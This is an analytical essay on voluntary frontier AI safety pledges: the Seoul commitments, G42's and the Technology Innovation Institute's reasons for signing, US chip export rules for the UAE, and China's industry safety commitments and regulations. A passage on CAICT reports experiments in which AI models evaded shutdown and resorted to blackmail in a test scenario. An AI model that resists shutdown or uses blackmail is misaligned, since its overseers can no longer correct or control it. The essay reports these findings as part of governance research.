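G42 also signed the same text on the same day as Microsoft and OpenAI, two of the three companies that the House committee had described as at risk from G42. A Microsoft executive defending the investment in Washington could now point out that G42 had accepted the same safety commitments as America's leading developers.

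The argument that G42 signed to reassure American officials is weakest on their main concern, which was who would get the chips. The pledge did not restrict either G42's or Zhipu's choice of customers. Officials could also learn little about G42 from its signature, because any applicant could sign without sacrificing anything. Selling its Chinese investments was a much better signal because it required a sacrifice.

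At most, G42 could hope that signing would remove a possible objection and reassure its American partners. That was probably enough reason to sign, since the pledge required so little.

### Concern, branding or imitation

G42 may also have been sincere when it signed. In February 2025 it published the safety framework it had promised, and Cabral quotes Peng Xiao in *Abu Dhabi’s G42 launches AI safety framework* as saying that "with such power comes responsibility". Publication shows that the company took the promise seriously enough to do some work on it, but it does not show why, since a company that wanted to impress Washington would have published a framework too.

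Another possibility is that the signature was part of a national effort to make the UAE known for AI. The joint press release about Microsoft's investment described it as strengthening the UAE's position as "a global AI hub". The ambition has since grown, with Peng Xiao arguing at a Dubai conference in October 2026 that the UAE could become an exporter of intelligence instead of energy (Abigael, 2026, *UAE has opportunity to reinvent itself as exporter of intelligence*).

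Unlike G42's chip problem, national branding explains why two Emirati organisations signed. The UAE had two original signatories, as many as South Korea, the co-host, and more than China, France or Canada. Nobody has shown that the government arranged this, but two organisations so close to Abu Dhabi's rulers are unlikely to have joined a British and Korean initiative without its consent.

G42 may simply have been copying its peers, too. It has continued to join groups that its American suppliers belong to. In July 2026 it joined the Open Secure AI Alliance, which Nvidia had started (Combs, 2026, *UAE's G42 joins Open Secure AI Alliance started by Nvidia*). But it is hard to tell whether G42 was imitating its peers or seeking their trust, because they were also the companies whose chips, cloud services and money it needed.

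I would expect these motives to have worked together, but they differ in how much they explain.

Branding is a plausible motive for both Emirati signatories. The need for American trust is a stronger explanation for G42 than for the Technology Innovation Institute, because Congress was threatening to blacklist only G42.

### What got G42 its chips

If the pledge helped G42 in Washington, later US decisions might show it. In May 2025 the United States and the UAE agreed to cooperate on AI and semiconductors. In *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment*, Freifeld (2026) reports for Reuters that a preliminary agreement that year allowed the UAE to import hundreds of thousands of Nvidia chips. Officials also granted licences to companies such as G42, but these were contentious, partly because the companies might serve Chinese customers, an objection that predated both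 G42's divestment and its pledge.

The main change came on 10 July 2026, when the Commerce Department allowed G42 and its subsidiary Core42 to receive advanced AI chips without a licence. The Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026) gives the department's reasons: decades of cooperation against Iran, the UAE's status as a Major Defense Partner since September 2024, and its "key role" in Operation Epic Fury, the American and Israeli strikes on Iran that began in February 2026. It also cites trade, more than $1 trillion of Emirati investment in the United States, and the UAE's own export controls, which an American officer stationed in the country helps to monitor.

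The rule does not mention the Seoul commitments, G42's safety framework or the dangers of any AI model. The law firm Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026) likewise summarises the official reasons as defence ties, support for American security interests and promises to protect technology. The Jerusalem Post's *US rewards UAE aid in Iran war with expanded access* describes the decision as a reward for help in the war.

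The conditions are much more specific than anything in the Seoul text. G42 can receive chips without a licence only if every end user is on the department's approved list. Separate restrictions on dangerous uses and users still apply. The approval expires on 6 April 2027, and G42 and Core42 must apply again unless they have become American companies by then. Officials will judge applications case by case, based on American security and foreign policy interests and the applicant's "compliance capabilities and track record".

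The table shows who signed in Seoul and who received what under the rule. The last column refers to Strategic Trade Authorization, an exemption for some military, space and other sensitive goods.

| Organisation | Seoul signatory | Advanced AI chips in the UAE | Strategic Trade Authorization |
|---|---|---|---|
| G42 and its subsidiary Core42 | Yes (G42) | No licence needed until 6 April 2027 | No |
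| Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI | Yes | No licence needed | Yes |
| Apple, Oracle | No | No licence needed | Yes |
| MGX, an Emirati state-backed investor | No | Licence needed, but officials intend to review applications favourably | No |
| Technology Innovation Institute | Yes | Not named | Not named |

Officials were not rewarding companies for signing the Seoul commitments. Apple and Oracle never signed, yet they received broader access than G42, which did. The Technology Innovation Institute also signed but is not on the list. It might qualify under a general approval for Emirati government agencies, but that approval excludes state-owned corporations and agencies' contractors and grantees, so its eligibility would depend on its legal status.

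Zhipu made the same promises as G42 but ended up on the Entity List. The difference was the two companies' relationships with China and the United States.

Money and politics may also have helped the UAE. Senator Elizabeth Warren objected that the Emirati royal behind G42 and MGX had secretly bought 49% of World Liberty Financial, a cryptocurrency company linked to President Trump's family. *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026) reports that MGX had used the company's digital currency for a $2 billion investment in the exchange Binance. Warren also raised the risk of technology reaching China. Core42's chief executive, Talal Al Kaissi, argued instead that the export rule would strengthen AI security, according to *US decision to raise UAE export status will strengthen AI security* (Combs, 2026).

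G42 has responded to the ownership condition by considering a much larger concession than a pledge. In July, the Wall Street Journal reported that G42 was thinking of selling shares to American investors, according to the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan (2026). By September, G42 was in early talks to bring in an American company as majority shareholder or set up a new entity in the United States, but had made no final decision, according to a report relayed by the Chinese financial site Eastmoney (2026).

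The original Microsoft agreement could not have cited the Seoul commitments because it predates them. The individual licences issued before the 2026 rule could have, and a clause in one of them requiring G42 to keep its Seoul promises would be good evidence that the pledge had practical weight. No official or company appears to have pointed to such a clause. On the public evidence, G42 got its chips because of binding terms and the alliance with Washington, and the pledge helped little, if at all.

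### Why the institute signed

The Technology Innovation Institute had less to gain in Washington than G42 did. The House committee's letter was about G42, and Microsoft was not buying a stake in the institute, which is a government-funded laboratory. The institute more likely signed to gain international standing, since the British press release gave it the same prominence as Zhipu even though its Falcon 2 model was small.

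G42 published a framework and the institute did not, perhaps partly because their reasons for signing differed. An organisation that signs for recognition gets most of the benefit on the day of the announcement, whereas G42 still had to deal with American officials and partners for years afterwards. Two cases cannot prove this explanation, and the institute may simply have thought its models were too weak to need a framework.

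### Open models and the promise to hold back

Taken literally, Aaraj's remark about open source means that the institute's policy is to publish its language models for anyone to download. It can do that and keep its Seoul promise only while its models stay below its threshold, which was easy in May 2024.

If the institute built a much stronger Falcon, it would have to choose between releasing the weights and keeping the model on its own servers. A company that hosts its own model can release it cautiously, watch how people use it and withdraw it if something goes wrong. If the institute released the weights, it could take down the download page but could not recall the copies. It would have to judge before release whether the model would remain safe for years, while other people retrained it and connected it to better tools. An open developer therefore needs a wider margin of safety than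 a closed one, even if both are worried about the same danger.

The simplest solution is for the institute to publish most models and withhold any that fail the tests. That would satisfy the Seoul commitments, but the institute's commitment to open source would then have exceptions, and Aaraj did not mention any. The institute could also offer a new model through its own servers first and publish the weights after a period of testing. Or it could remove dangerous material from the training data, so that a user who strips out the model's refusals can get less of that material from it. This might work fairly well for instructions on growing pathogens. It would work less well for cyberattacks, which largely require the same skills as ordinary good programming.

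Like the institute, Meta and Mistral AI published model weights and signed in Seoul, so the organisers evidently did not regard open release as incompatible with the pledge. In the British press release, Meta's Nick Clegg pointed to the open-source safety tools that Meta had released to help developers use its models safely, but someone who wants to misuse a model can leave those tools out.

It is unclear whether the institute would withhold a model. It has government funding, so it may be under less pressure than a start-up to release its models. But open release made Falcon famous, and a model that nobody can download would do little for that reputation. Advice from its home government might not help much either, since that government also pays for its research. Because the institute has not published a framework, outsiders do not know which capabilities would lead it to keep a Falcon model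 closed.

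## The commitments Chinese industry wrote for itself

On 24 December 2024, seven months after the Seoul summit, 17 Chinese companies signed their own safety pledge, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments. The signatories included DeepSeek and the four technology giants that had stayed out of the Seoul commitments. The two pledges have a lot in common on testing, staffing and openness, but only the Seoul commitments include a promise to withhold a model whose risks the developer cannot control.

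### A pledge with a ministry behind it

The Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance (AIIA), a Chinese industry body, published the commitments, but they are not entirely the industry's own work. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, runs the alliance's secretariat and drafted the text, according to CAICT's *人工智能安全治理研究报告* (2025), a study of AI safety governance published in January 2026.

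Chinese industry initiatives usually follow government priorities, as Singer points out, so the ministry's support gives the AIIA commitments more weight than a trade body could give them alone. In 2019 and 2020, CAICT officials led working groups in the alliance that produced recommendations and a joint pledge on self-discipline. Singer describes these as the foundation for China's later regulations on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. Given that precedent, a company signing in December 2024 could reasonably have treated the new, non-binding text as a preview of regulation.

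Some of the signatories are hard to recognise in the English version, which translates their legal names literally. DeepSeek appears as Beijing DeepQuest, MiniMax as Shanghai Xiyu and 01.AI as Beijing Zero One Everything. ByteDance signed through its cloud business, Volcano Engine. Under their familiar names, the 17 are:

- **Technology groups:** Alibaba, Ant Group, Baidu, ByteDance, Huawei, Tencent
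- **Language model start-ups:** DeepSeek, MiniMax, Zhipu AI, 01.AI
- **Older AI companies:** 4Paradigm, iFlytek, Megvii, SenseTime
- **Telecoms and security:** China Mobile, China Telecom's AI subsidiary, 360

Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI are the only companies that have signed both pledges, and MiniMax and 01.AI signed the Chinese one first. Moonshot AI and Baichuan signed neither, despite their chief executives' warnings.

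### The six commitments

The China AI Industry Alliance's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments* (2024) has a short preamble and six paragraphs.

Under commitment I, a company designates a leader responsible for safety and sets up specialised teams. It manages risk throughout development and deployment, sets "realistic safety risk baselines" and takes appropriate precautions when it releases open-source models. Under commitment II, experts red-team each model before the company releases or updates it. For large models, they prioritise reasoning, decision-making and performance in industry, education, health care, finance and law.

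Commitments III and IV are mostly conventional computer security. Under them, a company watches for data poisoning, in which someone corrupts a model by planting bad material in its training data. It encrypts customers' data and controls who can see it. It monitors the hardware and software its models run on, pays for penetration tests (simulated break-ins) and prepares an emergency procedure.

Under commitment V, companies disclose how they govern safety and tell the public what a model can do, where it should be used and what might go wrong. Commitment VI covers research into newer applications such as agents, which carry out tasks on their own, and embodied AI, meaning robots and other machines with a model inside. Companies should look for bias, discrimination and "uncontrollable elements" in these applications and share what they find.

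A hospital or bank choosing a model would want most of this. The drafters prioritized medicine, finance and law, which suggests they were mainly worried about models performing badly where people depend on them. The Seoul commitments instead address the risk that a highly capable model helps someone cause a disaster, or that its developer loses control of it.

### The two texts compared

The table sets the AIIA commitments against the Seoul commitments on eight subjects, with the relevant paragraph of each in brackets.

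| Subject | Seoul commitments, May 2024 | AIIA commitments, December 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming | On the list of current good practices; risk assessment before release, and before and during training "as appropriate" (I) | Expert red-teaming before every release or update (II) |
| Accountable teams | Assigned roles, responsibilities and resources (VI) | A designated leader and specialised teams (I) |
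| Transparency | A published safety framework with a deadline; public reporting on implementation; an account of outsiders' role (opening promise, VII, VIII) | Disclosure of safety measures and of a model's abilities, limits and risks; no framework and no deadline (V) |
| Thresholds | The company defines when a severe risk would be intolerable and monitors how close each model is (II) | "Realistic safety risk baselines" (I) |
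| Stopping development | No development or deployment if the company cannot keep the risk below the threshold (IV) | No equivalent |
| Data security | No clause on training data or users' data | Protection against poisoning, encryption, access controls (III) |
| Infrastructure | Protection of unreleased model weights from hackers and insiders | Monitoring, penetration tests, emergency response (IV) |
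| Open-source release | No clause | "Appropriate safety measures" (I) |

Singer finds the wording identical in places. The closest matches are with the good practices that Seoul signatories affirmed in addition to their numbered promises. Those practices also include red-teaming, publishing a model's capabilities and limitations, and using AI to help solve the world's problems. The Chinese companies made many of the promises that Western developers had been making since 2023, but few of the newer ones about thresholds.

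The Chinese text is stronger than the Seoul text on some subjects. It has a line about open-source release, which matters a great deal in a country whose best-known models are free to download, although the word "appropriate" leaves the company to decide what to do. Red-teaming before each update is also more concrete than anything in the Seoul text on updates. An auditor could check much more easily whether a company has encrypted its customers' data than whether it chose a sensible threshold for biological risk.

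### A baseline is not a threshold

The phrase "realistic safety risk baselines" is the closest the Chinese pledge comes to a Seoul threshold. The Chinese wording, which is unchanged in the 2025 revision, describes baselines that "fit actual needs" (符合实际需求). In security work, a baseline is usually a minimum standard a system must meet, such as a required set of protections or a pass mark on a test, whereas a Seoul threshold is the maximum risk a company will accept.

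A model can meet the minimum and still be too dangerous. It might refuse nearly all the harmful requests in a standard test and run on well-protected servers, yet give a skilled attacker serious help with a cyberattack. The AIIA commitments allow a company to define its baseline as the absence of such abilities and refuse to release any model that fails, but they don't require it to. They also contain nothing about what a company must do when a model falls short.

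If Tarn, the invented developer whose model came close to its biological threshold, had signed only the AIIA commitments, it would still have a safety team and red-team the model before release. Its testers might concentrate on medical and legal questions, since those have priority, but good testers would probably try the laboratory questions too. If they found that the model could guide a novice through making a pathogen, Tarn would have to follow its own procedure for reducing risks and tell the public about those that remained. Nothing in the commitments would then prevent it from releasing the model.

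In the January 2026 study, CAICT advises developers to set criteria for how much frontier risk they will accept and cites OpenAI's Preparedness Framework as an example. As CAICT describes it, OpenAI grades risks on four levels and deploys a model only if it rates medium or lower. Yet in the same study CAICT summarizes the Seoul commitments as a promise to complete specified tests before release, without mentioning thresholds or withholding a model. This is only a passing summary, but CAICT seems comfortable recommending limits to companies as good management and less interested in having them promise publicly to obey them.

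### The July 2025 revision

CAICT's president, Yu Xiaohui, presented a new version, called the China AI Security and Safety Commitments Framework, at the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 26 July 2025. Representatives of Tsinghua University, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and another government think tank joined the presentation. The framework's sponsor is the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), a network of research institutions that serves as China's counterpart to an AI safety institute. Secrss (2025), a Chinese cybersecurity site, reprints CAICT's announcement and the full text in both languages.

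Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025) notes that the first five commitments stayed the same. The drafters changed the sixth and added a seventh.

In the new commitment VI, companies promise to study how people might abuse AI in "frontier fields" and to prevent abuse in "high-risk scenarios". This is a step towards the Seoul commitments, which are largely about severe misuse, but it is vague because the text does not specify the fields or the scenarios. Yu warned at the same session that advanced AI could help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, so the drafters probably had these dangers in mind, though a company could sign without agreeing that the commitment covers them.

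The revision also removes a passage from the 2024 version that asked companies to assess "uncontrollable elements" in agents and embodied AI. The passage was a weak safeguard, since it treated loss of control as a research topic on a par with bias. But it was the closest the Chinese companies' pledge came to acknowledging that a system might act against its developers' wishes, and nothing similar replaced it.

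Nobody appears to have explained the deletion, but it fits how CAICT ranks risks. In a report that November, CAICT gave loss of control and AI self-awareness a "medium-low" priority because it considered them very harmful but unlikely in the near term, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24*. CAICT added that they deserved long-term monitoring. The January 2026 study also discusses experiments in which OpenAI's o3 evaded shutdown in seven of 100 trials and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail in a test scenario. CAICT's experts evidently consider the problem real but not urgent enough for a pledge.

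Under the new commitment VII, companies take part in international discussions of AI safety and share their experience of finding and reducing risks. The rest covers public education, training and narrowing the gap between countries with and without AI, which are standard themes of Chinese AI diplomacy. The English translation is also aimed at foreign readers. In the Chinese preamble, self-discipline is a key to winning "the trust of society" (社会信任), which the English renders as the trust of "the international community".

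The revision did not add a threshold or a promise to stop.

### What the companies disclosed

Unlike the British and South Korean governments, CAICT set up a follow-up process. It asked the signatories to report by 15 March 2025, less than three months after they signed, on how they were carrying out the commitments. Concordia AI reports that CAICT asked how they organised their safety teams and which datasets they used for evaluations. CAICT also encouraged them to share their methods for assessing risk, and referred them to OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, two of the documents that had shaped the Seoul commitments.

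The results appeared in July 2025 on a website run jointly by CAICT and the alliance. By CAICT's count, 18 companies disclosed what they had done under the six commitments. The site also showed five new signatories, bringing the total to 22: the phone makers Honor and Vivo, the security companies Sangfor and Qi An-Xin, and the telecoms equipment maker ZTE. None of the five is a leading developer of language models.

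The site's disclosures summarised 43 common practices, which Concordia AI found "relatively generic" and of little use for understanding any particular company. Pooling the answers makes sense if the aim is to teach companies that are just starting out, but it prevents outsiders from checking any one company's statement against its conduct.

CAICT's January 2026 study gives some examples of what companies do. China Mobile has issued internal guidelines on the risks of its infrastructure and of the AI services it provides and uses. Alibaba checks its products throughout their life for compliance on personal information, content, model security and intellectual property. Alibaba and Tencent have also set up bodies to govern AI safety. These measures are consistent with commitment I. None of the examples includes a test result or specifies a result that would make the company cancel a release.

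CAICT's study acknowledges that developers struggle to turn abstract principles into practice and that companies have no common channel for sharing information about vulnerabilities. It also acknowledges that safety staff sit inside one business department and have trouble coordinating the rest of a large corporation, under a heading that translates roughly as "a small department can hardly move a big group". A pledge to have a safety team is only worth something if the team can overrule the people who want to launch the product, and the AIIA commitments do not give it that power.

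### Did DeepSeek drop out?

By 2025, DeepSeek was the Chinese developer best known abroad, so its attitude to the revised text attracted attention. *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* (Elmgren, Singer and Guest, 2025) counts DeepSeek among the important companies "conspicuously absent from the second round of commitments", a qualification to its otherwise fairly hopeful account of Chinese companies adopting safety promises.

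A reader commented below the article that this was highly misleading. The reader said the so-called second round was the alliance's plan for future work, so companies had not signed it yet. The reader also said that DeepSeek and other major companies had just disclosed how they were implementing the first set of commitments.

The framework's preamble names the members of CnAISDA as the ones launching it. CnAISDA's founding members are universities, laboratories and think tanks, and no list of companies follows the text. In the announcement that Secrss reprints, CAICT says it will work with "signatory companies" (签署企业) to put the framework into practice, which suggests that it regarded the existing signatories as already taking part. CAICT's January 2026 study gives the figure of 22 signatories for the December 2024 commitments. It mentions the July framework two sentences later but gives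 no number of signatories for it.

If there was no second signing, we can't conclude anything from DeepSeek's absence, and Alibaba and Tencent were absent too. DeepSeek remains a signatory to the original commitments.

The framework consists of seven commitments in the same form as the original six and reads like something meant for companies to adopt, so the reader was less accurate in calling it a work plan. The plan for further disclosure and testing is in CAICT's announcement, not the framework.

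It is harder to tell whether DeepSeek disclosed anything. CAICT gives a figure of 18 companies without naming them, so readers had to rely on a link to the disclosure website. DeepSeek was likely among them, because if all 18 were signatories, at most five were newcomers and at least 13 of the original 17 took part. Elmgren and colleagues do not cite a list of companies for the second round. A list that included DeepSeek's competitors but not DeepSeek would prove them right, but until someone produces one, the better reading is that DeepSeek neither joined a second round nor refused to.

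### CAICT's tests

CAICT also follows up by testing models itself, and the results are more informative than the disclosures. In 2025 it examined 15 open-source coding models from three signatories: nine from Alibaba, four from Zhipu and two from DeepSeek. It rated one as a controllable risk, three as low risk, nine as medium and two as high.

Concordia AI reports that people without expertise got working attack code from the models in 32.7% of attempts, and that 9.5% of the outputs could do real harm without any changes. The models refused less than 40% of more sophisticated prompts, and resisted 53.7% of requests to rewrite existing code for malicious purposes.

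CAICT published the ratings without naming the two high-risk models, so users cannot tell which ones to avoid. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* (2026), an issue of Jeffrey Ding's newsletter of translations from Chinese, notes that CAICT anonymises most of its findings. Companies volunteer for the tests and might not do so without anonymity.

The tests also show why the missing clause matters. The models were open-source, so anyone could already download them. CAICT found that two carried a high risk of malfunction or misuse, but the AIIA commitments did not require any particular response. A Seoul signatory whose model crossed the company's own threshold for cyberattacks would at least have had to explain why the model was still available. Zhipu, one of the three developers, was a Seoul signatory, but it is not known whether either high-risk model was Zhipu's.

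CAICT tests for more than dangerous abilities. Its April 2024 benchmark included questions about a model's desire for power and hostility to humanity, but a 2025 update was entirely about hallucination, or making things up. All 15 models in that evaluation hallucinated more than 10% of the time, according to ChinAI's *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)*. Hallucination is a serious problem for a hospital, but like the priorities in commitment II, it has little to do with catastrophe.

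CAICT invited companies to register for a new round for 2026, with evaluations in June and July and certificates for the participants. It planned to publicise the outcome, but no results appear to be public as of early December 2026. The list of signatories also does not seem to have grown beyond the 22 that CAICT counted in January. Individual companies have still taken steps on safety. Concordia AI, for example, lists a new safety department at ByteDance among its topics for October 2026. Commitment I calls for this kind of step, but there is no sign that the pledge was the reason for it.

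### The rules that already bind them

China has had binding rules on generative AI since 2023, and they work quite differently from either pledge. A Chinese company could argue, with some justification, that it doesn't need to promise to hold back a dangerous model because the state can already stop it.

Under the Interim Measures on generative AI services, which regulators issued in July 2023, a developer must register a chatbot or image generator before offering it to the public. The company first tests the model against a bank of questions about prohibited risks. It then gives the internet regulator access so that officials can check the model's performance. Both the provincial and the national authorities must approve. Concordia AI compares the process to licensing and counts 302 registered systems by the end of 2024, 238 of them registered that year.

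The duties continue after launch. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Serious Incident Reporting & Government Notifications* (2025), a provider that detects illegal content or misuse must promptly stop generating the material, fix the problem and inform the authorities. Separate rules from January 2023 require deepfake services to remove harmful content, keep records and report the incident. The Seoul signatories made no commitments this specific about incidents.

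A national standard that took effect on 1 November 2025 shows what the regulators test for. Among other things, the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025) contains these requirements:

- A company may not train on a data source if more than 5% of a sample is "illegal and unhealthy" information.
- At least 90% of the model's sampled outputs must be free of all 31 types of risk that the standard lists.
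- The model must refuse questions that are obviously extreme or that obviously invite illegal content, and answer all others.
- The company must inspect the model regularly for backdoors, hidden triggers that make it misbehave.

The standard supports registration and testing, so developers have good reason to follow it. Translators at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology caution that officials may find the stricter parts hard to enforce because Chinese companies compete fiercely and release new models quickly. DeepSeek, MiniMax and 01.AI are listed among the organisations that drafted the standard, along with Alibaba's and Huawei's cloud businesses. DeepSeek helped write these official rules in the same year that it supposedly stayed out of the voluntary commitments.

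These figures are far more exact than anything in the Seoul commitments, and the regulator makes the decision instead of the company. But they measure different risks. The testing guidance that preceded the standard concentrates on content that violates "core socialist values", on discrimination and on commercial violations, and mentions misuse in biology and cyberattacks only as long-term risks. A model could comfortably meet the 90% requirement and still be able to help make a weapon, because an average over thousands of ordinary questions reveals little about the worst answer a determined user can extract.

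The standard is also narrower in scope than the Seoul commitments, which cover a model's whole life. It applies to services for the public, so a company can train a very powerful model and use it internally without meeting these requirements. This difference matters more as developers use their strongest models for their own research.

The newest binding rules overlap with the first AIIA commitment. Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* (2026) describes measures on ethics review that the industry ministry and nine other bodies issued on 2 April 2026. Companies, universities and research institutes must set up committees to review AI projects. This fits Singer's expectation that voluntary practice would turn into obligation, but it is one case, and the measures come from a separate line of policy on the ethics of science that is older than the pledge.

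The pledge still goes beyond the law in at least one respect, because commitment II calls for tests before every release and update. Chinese regulation of frontier AI does not require regular red-teaming and relies mainly on researchers' ethics and timely reports to the government, according to ChinAI's summary of an interview with Zhang Linghan, a law professor who also helped draft the national standard.

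Neither the law nor the pledge provides a rule for halting work on a model because its abilities have become too dangerous. In an essay that Concordia AI summarised in late 2025, Zhou Hui, a legal scholar at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, argued that the State Council, China's cabinet, should have the authority to suspend the development or deployment of AI that threatens human survival, under strict conditions to prevent abuse. Under this proposal the government would decide when to stop, whereas the Seoul commitments leave that decision to the company. Zhou acknowledged that Chinese lawyers disagree about whether the country needs a comprehensive AI law. Experts were still circulating drafts of such a law in October 2026.

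## Whether a safety norm passed from one bloc to the other

The Chinese industry pledge of December 2024 has much in common with the Seoul commitments, and some researchers conclude that a safety norm passed from Western developers to Chinese ones, a process political scientists call norm diffusion.

Whether a safety norm passed from one bloc to the other depends on the norm. The practice of testing models for dangerous abilities and disclosing them publicly spread to China, though it was already circulating before Seoul. The promise to stop at a risk threshold has spread less. Chinese researchers have adopted thresholds, and one Chinese developer has recently recommended them, but the pledge signed by most large Chinese companies still doesn't include that promise. Two Gulf organisations signed the Seoul text unchanged.

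### What counts as diffusion

Martha Finnemore and Kathryn Sikkink's "International Norm Dynamics and Political Change" (1998) defines a norm as a standard of appropriate behaviour for actors with a given identity. It divides a norm's life into three stages. During emergence, a few committed people, called norm entrepreneurs, persuade others to accept the standard. If enough states agree, a cascade begins, in which others join largely because they want the approval of those that already have. In the final stage, internalisation, people follow the norm without arguing about it. Finnemore and Sikkink thought a cascade rarely starts before about a third of states have adopted the norm, though some states count for more than others.

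By this measure, the promise to stop at a threshold is recent. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, METR, an American non-profit that evaluates AI models, dates the idea to its own work in 2023. Anthropic adopted the first such policy that September. The organisers in Seoul tried to start a cascade by having sixteen organisations sign at once. The theory was about states, so it doesn't establish what share of companies would be enough to start a cascade.

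In "How Ideas Spread" (2004), Amitav Acharya objected that accounts like this pay too little attention to the people who receive the ideas. Acharya studied how Southeast Asian governments handled foreign ideas about security and found that they adapted the ones they could use and rejected the rest. They attached a new idea to an existing practice and removed whatever clashed with it, a process Acharya called localisation. It depends on respected local advocates and works best when the foreign idea strengthens institutions they already value.

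The Chinese pledge looks like a good example. CAICT, the government think tank that drafted it, had been organising self-discipline pledges for the AI industry since 2019. For this one it added red-teaming and public disclosure, along with a lot of conventional data security, but did not include a promise to withhold a model.

If every similarity between Chinese and foreign texts counts as diffusion and every difference counts as localisation, no Chinese text could count against the theory. Supporting the theory requires some independent evidence that Chinese drafters worked from foreign material, such as a citation, a borrowed tool or a participant's account.

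### Four ways a norm can spread

Beth Simmons, Frank Dobbin and Geoffrey Garrett (2006) identified coercion, competition, learning and emulation as four mechanisms by which liberal economic and political policies spread. Each leaves different evidence, which helps to analyse the Chinese and Gulf cases.

Coercion means that a stronger party makes adoption a condition of something the weaker party needs. G42 is the obvious candidate, because American officials controlled its supply of chips. But they set conditions on Chinese suppliers and the users of the hardware, not on safety thresholds, so the pressure only indirectly encouraged G42 to sign. Zhipu had no comparable incentive, since nobody offered to keep it off the Entity List in return for a safety framework.

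Companies may also adopt a standard because they expect to lose customers or investors without it. MiniMax is the most plausible example because it has large overseas revenue. But while competition gives companies a reason to announce safety tests, it also puts a company at a disadvantage if it withholds a model while its rivals release theirs. The easier parts of the norm, such as announcing tests, should therefore spread faster than the practice of withholding models, which is roughly what happened among the companies that signed the Chinese pledge.

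Learning occurs when people look at what others have done and conclude that it works. When CAICT asked its signatories to report on their own practices, it referred them to OpenAI's and Anthropic's safety frameworks, so it evidently thought Chinese companies could learn from those frameworks. The clearest case of learning is the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute that borrowed both ideas and test software from abroad.

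Emulation is copying respected peers without much regard for whether the practice works. The Technology Innovation Institute is probably an example. It signed alongside OpenAI and Google when its models were too small for the promises to matter, and it never published the framework it had promised. Zhipu's wish for a place among the leading developers also seems to reflect emulation, although its chief executive's earlier contact with safety researchers suggests some learning.

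### The argument that Seoul shaped the Chinese pledge

Singer makes the most direct case, concluding that there are good reasons to think the Chinese commitments were "directly inspired by Seoul". Spelled out, the argument for diffusion runs like this:

1. CAICT and its industry alliance published the Chinese text seven months after the Seoul commitments.
2. The two texts resemble each other, in places word for word.
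3. People behind the Chinese text were in contact with people behind the Seoul text.
4. So the Seoul text shaped the Chinese one.

Singer relies mainly on the resemblance between the Chinese pledge and the Seoul commitments. He also points to China's habit of issuing its own version of a commitment before joining an international one. On this view, the pledge was a step towards joining the Seoul commitments, and more Chinese companies might then sign them. Two did so within two weeks of his article.

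The Chinese pledge came after the Seoul commitments, but that timing proves little. It also came seventeen months after the White House obtained voluntary commitments from seven American companies in July 2023. The Central Committee's call for AI safety oversight, made between the Seoul and Chinese pledges, gave a government think tank good reason to produce something on the subject that year.

There is indirect evidence of contact. Singer reports that the Seoul drafters approached Chinese companies, and Zhipu signed both documents. Nobody has publicly identified a CAICT drafter who discussed the text with anyone who had worked on the Seoul commitments. This gap matters less because CAICT's staff could already read the full Seoul text on the British government's website.

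The remaining evidence is the resemblance, which raises a problem familiar to scholars who trace how old manuscripts descend from one another. If two manuscripts share a passage that was already in an older one, that doesn't show that either scribe copied from the other. The useful evidence of copying is a change that first appears in one manuscript and later in the other.

The closest matches between the two pledges are in the Seoul commitments' list of good practices, such as red-teaming. The matching practices are all in the 2023 White House commitments, and the Seoul drafters kept the wording almost unchanged. The Seoul commitments added the published safety framework, the thresholds and the promise to stop, none of which appear in the Chinese text. The resemblance is therefore equally consistent with a CAICT drafter working from the Seoul text or from the White House text. Singer's article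 doesn't compare the Chinese text with the White House commitments.

The commitment to put named people in charge of safety may be an exception, as it is more prominent in the Seoul text than in the White House one. But China's Data Security Law of 2021 already required organisations handling important data to appoint a responsible person and a management body, so a Chinese drafter could have taken the idea from domestic law. Another candidate is the phrase "realistic safety risk baselines", which might mean a threshold without the rule to stop when it is crossed, but might equally be ordinary security jargon.

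Chinese officials and researchers were already interested in AI safety before the Seoul summit, which also partly explains the pledge. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) traces worries about catastrophic AI risk among Chinese technical experts back to the late 2010s. In 2019 Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs, led work on principles for safe and controllable AI. In 2021 the science ministry published ethical norms that called for AI to remain under human control at all times.

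Domestic demand explains the choice of methods less well. China's binding rules on generative AI mainly concern politically sensitive content, whereas expert red-teaming before each release was a practice of American developers. CAICT probably drew on existing international safety promises, most of them American in origin, and adapted them for its own members. Seoul may well have prompted it to write the pledge when it did. An interview with one of the drafters could settle the matter.

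### Red lines in Shanghai

The Shanghai AI Laboratory offers some evidence that the practice of setting thresholds reached China. Although it never signed the Seoul commitments, in July 2025 it published a Frontier AI Risk Management Framework with Concordia AI, a Beijing social enterprise. The framework sets explicit thresholds and describes what should happen when a model reaches them.

The framework sets red lines, which mark unacceptable outcomes, and yellow lines, which are early warnings tied to concrete scenarios that could lead to those outcomes. To work out how a scenario might unfold, evaluators consider where people will use the model, who or what could cause harm through it, and which abilities would make the harm possible.

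The answers place a model in a green, yellow or red zone. A developer can release a green model normally and keep monitoring it. A yellow model needs stronger safeguards and controlled deployment. If a model is red, the developer suspends development, deployment or both until it has reduced the risk. If Tarn, the invented developer from earlier, used this system, its model's good score on the laboratory questions would probably put the model in the yellow zone, well before anyone had to decide whether to suspend work.

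Apart from the vocabulary, this is very close to the thresholds in the Seoul commitments. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) traces efforts to define intolerable risks from AI to the Seoul summit, which suggests, but does not establish, that Shanghai's approach came directly from Seoul.

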